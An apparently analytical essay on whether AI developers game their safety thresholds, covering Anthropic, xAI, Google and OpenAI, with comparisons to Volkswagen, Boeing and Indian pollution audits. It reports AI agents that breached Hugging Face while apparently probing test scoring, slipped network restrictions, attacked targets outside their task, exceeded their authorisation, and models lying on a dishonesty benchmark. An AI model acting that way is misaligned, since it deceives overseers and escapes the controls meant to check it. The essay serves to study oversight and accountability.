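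That impression was strong. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, once told a critic that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were "very clear". Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. After the rewrite, Hubinger replied that he had only been explaining where the policy's lines were, not claiming they would never move. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that employees, himself included, had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound much firmer than they were.

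The exception for careless rivals doesn't fully answer the charge either. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it once promised.

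Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use its exception. He decided against it partly because he expected nobody would react and other companies would learn they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change early was more honest than quietly breaking the promise just before a release. But Anthropic could announce the end of its current commitments in the same way, so Mowshowitz has good reason to give them less weight.

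### What a softer rule gives up

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and that keeping the promise to do so would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. They see value in the Risk Reports, especially for models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

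Williams and Freund doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would alarm the public as much as a company halting its work. Chris Painter of METR told TIME he was concerned that, without a tripwire, danger could rise slowly and never produce a moment that makes people act.

A softer rule gives developers less reason to test weakly, but also less reason to invest in safeguards. In the previous section's invented example, cutting the cost of declaring a crossing from $8 billion to $200 million removed most of the gain from weak testing. It also cut the most that an honest developer would pay for safeguards that avoid the cost, from $5.2 billion to about $130 million.

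Karnofsky answers that a large penalty is useful only if the company can do something to avoid it. If no amount of money will buy adequate safeguards in time, a company threatened with a shutdown can only stop or game the threshold, and he doesn't believe that any leading developer would stop for long because of such a policy. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 are some evidence against that prediction, although he was talking about significant, unilateral slowdowns. His argument is much weaker when safeguards are expensive but possible, because the threat of a shutdown could lead a company to fund work that it wouldn't fund just to avoid embarrassment.

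### A rule that binds everyone

Anthropic's official reason for the change is that it can't control the total risk alone. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Karnofsky doesn't think the race is currently a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity. In the earlier two-company example, such a company would be a rival that pushes whatever the developer does.

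The natural conclusion is that someone outside the companies should impose the rule on all of them. Anthropic says third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Developers and their staff called for a common pace in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did the same in an essay that September.

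Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real, but in early 2026 they thought Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation fell short of what its own argument required. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's leaders had spent years avoiding stating the problem plainly in public. Karnofsky blames a lack of political will, and says lawmakers much prefer to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz points out that this preference also gives companies a reason to stick to demanding commitments, since a practice that every developer has abandoned is harder to write into law.

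Habryka instead concludes from the failure of voluntary thresholds that safety advocates should have worked on slowing AI development directly, through measures such as liability for harm or limits on new data centres, and should do so now. Karnofsky replies that he has seen even less political support for slowing AI down immediately, and that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards has changed what companies do.

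Karnofsky and the people who expect developers to push against their thresholds agree that a company is under pressure when it judges whether it has crossed a threshold with serious consequences for it. They disagree about what to change. Karnofsky would make the consequences of an unwelcome finding less severe, but one could also keep them and have someone outside the company make the judgement.

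That second change would still be needed under a common rule. If each company ran its own tests, each could still have a strong reason to test weakly, because a company that evades a rule its rival obeys can win the rival's customers. Yet version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and the report's public version leaves out important information. Karnofsky wants reviews sooner, but he says suitable reviewers are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community, and employee donations could become a major source of income for the nonprofits that might do the reviews.

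## What AI developers did near their own thresholds

xAI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each either had a model close to one of their thresholds or rewritten a threshold as their models improved. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, which wouldn't reveal that a developer had run weak tests and told nobody. These cases are therefore better evidence of how companies handle awkward results than of how often they avoid getting them.

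### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the easiest rule to check because it was a single number. In a framework dated 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of releasing a model that the model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a public test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Testers ask the model a question in a situation that rewards lying, ask it again neutrally to find out what the model believes, and compare the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it. xAI used this rate as a stand-in for the risk of people losing control of an AI system. xAI's threshold was therefore a risk threshold rather than a capability threshold, because it concerned what a model tends to do, not what it can do.

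The limit was so lenient that a model could lie on 49% of the questions and still pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on LessWrong, calls the limit "comically bad".

Six days later, xAI reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, without mentioning the limit it had just set. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which describes the model's tests, gives two reasons for not worrying. The model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time, and xAI didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant. xAI thought the rate might be partly due to its safety training, which teaches the model to answer any request that isn't clearly malicious.

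Neither reason appears in the rule, which had no exception for coding models. xAI also wrote in the same model card that it ran these tests because people could use the model for general chat. If the worry is loss of control, a coding agent that runs commands on real computers seems more dangerous than a chatbot. The LessWrong critique also questions xAI's reasoning on this point, and notes that the company never directly acknowledged breaking its rule.

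However, a company trying to hide a violation wouldn't publish the number that proves it. Perhaps the staff who released the model didn't consider the limit binding. The framework describes its thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize", which would be an odd way to state a condition for release.

In September, xAI released Grok 4 Fast, which can either reason before it answers or answer immediately. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. When xAI added an instruction to tell the truth, the rates fell to 21% and 54%, so the non-reasoning mode was over the limit with or without the instruction. xAI didn't say whether the limit applied to each mode separately.

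xAI also contradicted itself about that instruction. It writes in one passage that it put the instruction into the product, and in another that the released product had no such instruction and that developers who cared about truthfulness should add one. If the second passage is correct, xAI left out an easy fix that it said in its August framework it was already using.

xAI released Grok 4.1 two months later, and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports MASK scores of 49% with reasoning and 46% without. Both versions passed, though both did worse than Grok 4, which scored 43%. Because MASK has about 1,000 questions, the 49% score has a standard error of roughly 1.6 percentage points, so xAI couldn't really tell whether the true rate was below the limit. The score is weak evidence that xAI stopped training as soon as the model passed, because one score isn't bunching and xAI had published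 two results well over the limit in the previous three months.

xAI had another numerical limit, under which its systems had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The filter on Grok 4.1 missed 3% of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry ones. When testers added text designed to fool the filter, it missed 20% and 12%. The framework doesn't specify which kind of test counts. The model might also have refused some of the requests that got past the filter, so these figures don't prove a violation.

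The same model card contains an example of testing that was weak by mistake. xAI believed it had been measuring how often its models refused harmful requests in six languages. While testing Grok 4.1, it found that the results in its earlier model cards covered only the English requests. It disclosed the error and warned readers not to compare the old results with the new ones.

### How xAI's measure changed in 2026

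xAI (2025) kept the 1 in 2 limit in a new framework dated 30 December, which it wrote to comply with California's transparency law. After that, both the test and the rule changed.

| Date | Model | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | MASK | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
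| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% with a single agent, no result for several |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.9% |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) doesn't explain how the company modified MASK. It compares the new model's 27% with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure xAI had published for the original test, so the comparison may mix two versions. xAI didn't test the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because MASK has to replace the instructions that those copies rely on. That is a reasonable technical obstacle, but it meant that xAI released a product in a mode for which it had no result on its own release condition.

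The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June dropped the limit. It doesn't mention MASK or give any numerical cutoff. xAI promises to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

The August result comes from a test that no longer counts a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This change is sensible, since an actor reading a false line isn't lying, but it makes it impossible to tell how much of the drop from 49% to 1.9% comes from greater honesty and how much from the new grading. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) also lists the MASK result among several that the company corrected five days after publishing them.

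xAI writes in the same document that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge. The June framework contains no number to compare the scores with. On a test of practical virology, the model scored 67.4%, while xAI's earlier model cards put human experts at about 22%. A reader can't work out how much higher a model would have to score before xAI considered the threshold crossed.

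The timing is some evidence that xAI didn't drop the limit in order to release its next model, because its latest reported rate, 27%, was already within the limit. xAI also had a legitimate reason to rewrite the framework, since much of the new text follows the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The 2025 releases are harder to excuse, because xAI shipped two products with results over its limit and explained neither as an exception.

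### Google's revised cyber threshold

Google DeepMind revised its cyber threshold in September 2025, about two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro. The old threshold was met if a model could help with serious attacks enough to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. The new one was met if the help was enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the company's early warning for cyberattacks. Google reported that a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, also reached the warning level but not the threshold itself, and it released the model.

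The new wording is closer to what people care about, since cheaper attacks matter only if they lead to more harm, but it is harder to test. Testers can estimate how much time a model saves an attacker, but extra harm depends on how many attackers there are, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. The change therefore gave Google more room for judgment just as its models were getting close to the threshold. Nobody outside the company has shown that Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the old threshold, so the case shows only that Google had an opportunity to game the rule.

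### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI called this a precaution because it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The dispute was over which protections the rating required. OpenAI's framework describes protections against misuse by customers and against a model pursuing its own goals, as well as security controls against theft. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the second kind. OpenAI replied that a High cyber rating required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

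Outsiders had noticed well before this that the requirements were vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the protections against misuse. OpenAI's interpretation may be what the drafters meant, but it was the less demanding of two possible readings, and the people who adopted it had a model ready to sell.

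This dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. California isn't known to have taken public enforcement action over the release, but that doesn't show OpenAI followed its framework. Regulators decline to bring cases for many reasons, and no court has ruled on what the framework meant.

### Anthropic's thresholds for automated research

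Under Anthropic's old policy, a model crossed the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic was finding this hard to rule out when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. After the rewrite, its remaining promises to delay applied only to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic's later findings help show why the wording matters. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It noted that it used its own models to make these ratings.

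If a model led a quarter of the work, it would be much harder to argue that the old, lower threshold was still far off. That wouldn't settle the question, because leading work under supervision is different from doing someone's whole job.

The figure is less alarming by the new standard. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace this way. This is only a rough guide, because Claude presumably also speeds up the work that people lead, and because the supply of computing power limits how many experiments anyone can run.

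So Anthropic moved its strongest remaining promises from a threshold it was struggling to show it hadn't crossed to one it could more easily say it hadn't reached. There is a good innocent explanation, which is that a threshold based on one junior employee's job is awkward to test and only loosely related to catastrophe, whereas a doubling of AI progress would plainly matter. Anthropic had also volunteered that its assessment was subjective, and it would have had no reason to do that if it wanted to hide the problem. We don't know whether it would have declared the old threshold crossed later in 2026 if it had kept it.

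### OpenAI's rule for a Critical model

OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold is the best test so far, because the rule had large consequences and OpenAI declared that a model had crossed it. The version in force dated from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised it as having stronger requirements for sufficiently minimizing a risk.

OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level. It also required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development, irrespective of deployment plans", so it couldn't meet the requirement just by not releasing the model.

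The drafters had good reason to cover development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems may do so during training or testing, before any customer has used it. In April 2025 this risk may have seemed remote. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high".

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, though it had meant to isolate them during the test. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them.

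OpenAI hadn't been running its new monitoring system on the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is what one would expect from weak elicitation, since a low estimate of the model's abilities led to weaker protection. It could have been an honest mistake, but it happened at one of the best-resourced developers in the world and involved the kind of capability its framework was supposed to track.

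The breach raised the question of whether OpenAI already had a Critical model in July. One way for a model to qualify is to devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target. One could argue that the agents did this, since they broke into a real company that nobody had asked them to attack.

The other side can reply that one company isn't "many" systems, that Hugging Face may not have been as well defended as a bank or a power grid, and that an attack can succeed without being a new kind of attack. The framework covers what a model can do, but several hundred copies working together may do things that no single copy could. A developer that tested one agent at a time could find no Critical capability and still suffer a breach like this one.

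The definition doesn't resolve the disagreement, and only OpenAI had the authority to resolve it. OpenAI didn't base its eventual finding on the breach. In August it described the incident and the evidence about Astra, a different concern, as separate developments.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, and it began a partial pause. It also started monitoring every use of the model that involved tools.

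The company's language became firmer over the following days. At first it had only been unable to prove that Astra was safe, but on 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold.

OpenAI disclosed larger interruptions on the same day. It had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

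Constantin reports that the new monitoring samples every piece of text the model produces and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor. The monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power. If that is 20% on top of the training itself and OpenAI has a fixed number of chips, it can do about a sixth less training. An alarm after half an hour wouldn't necessarily prevent an attack, but it would let staff end one much sooner than in July.

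OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the same time. It said the document, much of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. That is plausible, because the old text barely covers groups of agents that attack outsiders during a test. But OpenAI was making these changes while it decided whether Astra had crossed one of the framework's thresholds.

The largest training run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI declared Astra Critical and approved its safeguards. The company began releasing the model on 3 September, first to a limited group of organisations and then more widely. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI restricts the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

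### How much the rule constrained OpenAI

OpenAI considered the safeguards ready by the time it declared Astra Critical. The duty to halt development therefore never took full effect, although OpenAI had paused some work earlier.

A critic could conclude that the company waited to declare the threshold crossed until doing so would impose little burden. The framework allows this because it doesn't set a deadline for reaching a finding. A developer can spend weeks gathering evidence, work on safeguards in the meantime, and announce the finding and the safeguards together.

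But in those weeks OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it had proof, slowed its training and accepted a permanent monitoring burden. A company determined to game its threshold would have avoided the Critical label altogether, as OpenAI probably could have. The definition is vague enough that OpenAI could have judged Astra to fall just short of it, and few outsiders would have had the evidence to object.

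The timing could also have an ordinary explanation. Testers needed time to find out whether Astra could attack hardened systems, and engineers were building protections in the meantime. If both groups were working towards the same planned launch, they would naturally finish at about the same time.

The public can't tell what OpenAI's staff believed about Astra between 7 August and 1 September. If they concluded in mid-August that it was Critical, the company delayed a finding that its rule required. If they were still unsure at the end of the month, the company went further than the rule required. An independent evaluator with access to the test logs and internal messages could probably determine which happened.

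The release also doesn't prove that the safeguards were adequate. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on a pre-release version of Astra, according to The Next Web. With OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, Sol. Customers use Astra with the filters on, so these rates don't measure how the product behaves for them. The results suggest that Astra was more likely than Sol to exceed its instructions, and that much of the protection against this depends on the filters.

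### The later pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped work again within three weeks of the release. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and had announced a broader pause by 25 September, covering the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier ones in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

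On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic also interrupted some of its work that summer. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, it reported that it had halted cyber tests by outside groups and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

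These decisions are the strongest evidence against the simple prediction that companies in a race will always carry on. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra stands out because Anthropic launched a new model in the same month and Google announced one two days after the report. In the one-shot race described earlier, holding back while rivals move ahead would normally put a company at a disadvantage. However, the details come from press reports, and OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, since customers won't pay much for an agent that ignores its limits.

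OpenAI and Anthropic made these later stops after a model had done something it shouldn't have or, with GPT-6.1 Astra, because it behaved badly in tests. None of the stops followed from a test score crossing a capability threshold. A breach is much harder to explain away than a test result, because the victim knows about it and nobody has to decide what "many" means before agreeing that it happened.

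A breach also creates the kind of loss that made it worthwhile for one company to hold back alone in the earlier two-company example. An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents damages OpenAI's reputation far more than Anthropic's. The pauses therefore fit the incentive argument if companies respond to losses they expect to bear themselves.

The precautionary ratings are weaker evidence of restraint because they restricted the companies so little. OpenAI could still sell GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic could still sell its models with the ASL-3 protections. Astra is more informative because a Critical rating could have stopped development for an unknown period. Even then, OpenAI managed to make the declaration and the release almost coincide.

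### Two explanations for each case

The table groups the cases by how the developer would have been pushing against a threshold if its motives were bad, and gives the most plausible innocent explanation for each. The public evidence does not prove that a developer deliberately gamed a threshold in any of these cases.

| Way of pushing | Case | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping just below the cutoff | xAI released Grok 4.1 at 49% against a limit of 50% | The score landed there by chance |
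| Weak testing | xAI's earlier refusal results covered only English requests | xAI made a technical error and disclosed it |
| Weak testing | OpenAI underestimated the model that breached Hugging Face and left it unmonitored | Staff misjudged a new kind of capability |
| Narrow reading | xAI released Grok 4 Fast with one mode over the limit | Staff applied the limit to the reasoning mode |
| Narrow reading | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics thought a High rating required | The framework was ambiguous, and OpenAI followed what it had meant |
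| Narrow reading | OpenAI declared Astra Critical only when its safeguards were ready | Testers needed until then to gather the evidence |
| Rewriting the rule | xAI removed its numerical limits in June 2026 | MASK was a poor measure, and European rules called for a new framework |
| Rewriting the rule | Google changed its cyber threshold before Gemini 3 Pro | The new wording is closer to actual harm |
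| Rewriting the rule | Anthropic replaced its thresholds for automated research | The old threshold was hard to test and only loosely tied to catastrophe |
| Rewriting the rule | OpenAI began revising its framework while assessing Astra | The Hugging Face breach had exposed gaps in the old text |
| Making an exception | xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9% because it was a coding model | Staff thought the honesty test mattered little for a coding tool |

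## Threshold gaming in other industries

Outsiders can't tell whether the AI developers in these cases were unlucky, mistaken or gaming their thresholds, because they can't repeat the tests or read the companies' internal messages. In other industries, outsiders have done both. Prosecutors read Volkswagen's emails, congressional investigators read Boeing's, and economists in India sent teams to repeat auditors' pollution measurements.

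Volkswagen and Boeing are well known because investigators caught them, so their cases are poor evidence of how often companies cheat. Studies of Indian factories, German banks and English hospitals are better evidence, because the researchers examined whole groups of organisations whether or not anyone suspected them.

### Volkswagen's software for passing the test

In 2004, the United States began phasing in much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases in car exhaust. To sell a new model, a manufacturer needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The application had to include results from a published test in which the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed sequence of speeds.

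In a statement of facts attached to the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that its supervisors had realised they couldn't design a diesel engine that met the new US emissions limit and still attracted enough American customers. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the emissions test by its standard sequence of speeds and ran the car's emission controls properly during it. On the road, the software weakened the controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

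Cheating also made the cars easier to sell. The larger engines used a urea solution to remove nitrogen oxides, and the software injected less of it on the road. This allowed the cars to have smaller urea tanks, which left more room in the boot, and to go longer between services.

Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the test-detecting software in the autumn of 2006 and raised the matter with the head of engine development. He decided to continue and told those at the meeting, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, some cars began to break down, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They responded by making the software better at detecting tests. Drivers don't turn the steering wheel when a car is tested on rollers, so the new version checked the wheel's angle. Volkswagen installed it during maintenance on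 cars already on the road and told customers that the update would improve their cars.

The scheme began to fail when West Virginia University measured diesel cars' emissions on the road, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Two of the three vehicles, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen staff learned of the results in March 2014. California's air regulator then asked increasingly detailed questions and ran its own tests, while Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical faults.

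Volkswagen's supervisors knew that disclosing its emissions-cheating software would be expensive. In April 2014, a task force briefed one of them on the possible fines per vehicle, and the company kept concealing the software. Regulators eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told California's regulator that some cars treated emissions differently when tested on rollers. The company admitted the cheating two weeks later, and employees in Germany were destroying documents during this period.

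About 585,000 vehicles sold in the United States had the software. Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of settlements worth about $11 billion for customers and a fund to offset the pollution. Under sentencing guidelines, the criminal fine would have been at least $17.1 billion, but prosecutors reduced it by about a fifth for cooperation and then credited the company with the $11 billion. The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total cost of the scandal at about $21 billion.

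Volkswagen's fines and settlements alone come to about $26,000 per vehicle, probably more than the price of some of its smaller models. Suppose, for illustration, that cheating earned the company $2,600 per vehicle. Cheating would then have been worthwhile only if the chance of paying those fines and settlements was below 10%. Supervisors who weighed the risk at all must have thought detection very unlikely or badly underestimated the penalties. Once the cars were on the road, the prospect of large fines also gave supervisors a reason to keep lying.

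The case is also evidence against relying on staff to expose deliberate cheating. Engineers knew about the software and some objected that it was wrong, but almost nine years passed before anyone admitted the cheating to a regulator.

### What Boeing told the regulator about MCAS

Boeing's threshold depended on a regulator's judgement, rather than a numerical limit like Volkswagen's. When a manufacturer updates an aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much extra training pilots of the older version need. Pilots can complete the FAA's Level B training on a computer. Simulator training costs airlines much more because they have to take pilots off their routes and find time on scarce machines.

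Under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, Boeing promised airlines that pilots of its existing 737 could switch to the 737 MAX without simulator training. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how much depended on this promise, based on company documents and interviews. In 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots couldn't fly the old and new versions interchangeably. It also agreed to cover the cost of any required training beyond ten hours. The MAX's chief project engineer told investigators that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

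In July 2014, Boeing announced that the 737 MAX wouldn't need simulator training, more than two years before the FAA made its decision. Partly to keep that promise, Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, a safety feature that might have led the FAA to require simulator training. A rule meant to give pilots enough training for a new aircraft therefore gave Boeing a reason to make the aircraft less safe.

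The most important new system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by automatically moving part of the tail to push the nose down. A faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger this.

In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the 737 MAX's MCAS software activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test and assumed that airline pilots would respond quickly. In 2015, FAA staff thought that several of the MAX's other systems would require simulator training, but the agency eventually required none and approved a computer course that took about two hours.

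When prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. The pilots had learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, but didn't correct the mistake. The group removed MCAS from its training report, and many pilots flew the MAX without knowing the system existed. A jury acquitted one of the two, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022, so the admission is stronger evidence against Boeing than against him.

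Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people. In January 2020, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

The criminal case against Boeing took almost five years and never reached a trial. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but in a deferred prosecution agreement filed with the charge, they agreed to drop it if Boeing kept certain promises. In May 2024, they told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement, according to The Texas Lawbook. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor didn't approve the deal (Fortune, 2025).

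On 29 May 2025, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing. The company had to pay $1.1 billion and take remedial action, according to the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that later heard a challenge from the victims' families. Fortune reports that the department thought a jury might spare Boeing any further punishment. Judge O'Connor dismissed the case that November because he believed he had no power to refuse, though he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (FlightGlobal). The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026. In April, the families asked the full court to review that decision, arguing that it lets companies "game the courts" (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

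Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the original certification complied with FAA regulations. If so, an aircraft can satisfy the rules and still be unsafe, because the people who decide what training its pilots need don't know the most important fact about it.

### Auditors chosen and paid by polluters

An obvious remedy for companies that misreport their own results is to require outside audits. The Indian state of Gujarat began doing this in 1996. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor, who visited three times and measured pollutants in the plant's air and water.

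Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers. The conflict of interest existed even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. The state regulator also punished polluters. In a single year, it cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants that researchers later studied.

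In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules for two years and left the rest under the usual system.

The researchers began assigning auditors to plants at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, they based pay on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

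The fee mattered because the usual price was too low to cover a proper audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, while properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently made up readings instead of taking measurements.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers repeated measurements at both groups of plants and compared them with the auditors' reports. The clearest results were for suspended particles, such as soot, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit.

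| Audit system | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeat readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants were over the limit. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%.

The auditors' readings could have bunched without anyone lying, if plants spent just enough on pollution control to pass or officials had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. But then the repeat readings should have bunched too, and they didn't. They also included more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so the auditors had made some clean plants look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues think they did this because writing down a narrow pass cost less than measuring and documenting a very clean plant.

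Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the usual system were false passes. The new system cut that rate by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the reform succeeded just by attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Compliance with the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Part of the estimated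 reduction in pollution comes from a few very high readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. There is some evidence about individual changes. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors working under the old system became more accurate after someone rechecked one of their plants. But Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on each other. For instance, if plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency, however well the job pays.

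### Banks that estimated their own risk

Regulators let German banks go further than Gujarat's factories and calculate the risk of their own lending. A bank must fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses without failing. Under the standard approach, the amount usually didn't depend on the bank's opinion of the borrower. When Germany adopted the Basel II rules in 2007, banks could ask their supervisor for permission to use their own models. The capital they needed then depended on their estimates of how likely each borrower was to default.

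Capital is expensive, so banks gained from low estimates of default risk. Under the Basel II formula, a bank that lowered its estimate of a borrower's chance of default from 2% to 1% cut the capital it needed by about a fifth, from about €9.20 to about €7.40 per €100 lent. These figures are for a business loan with 2.5 years to run, on which the bank would lose 45% of the money in a default.

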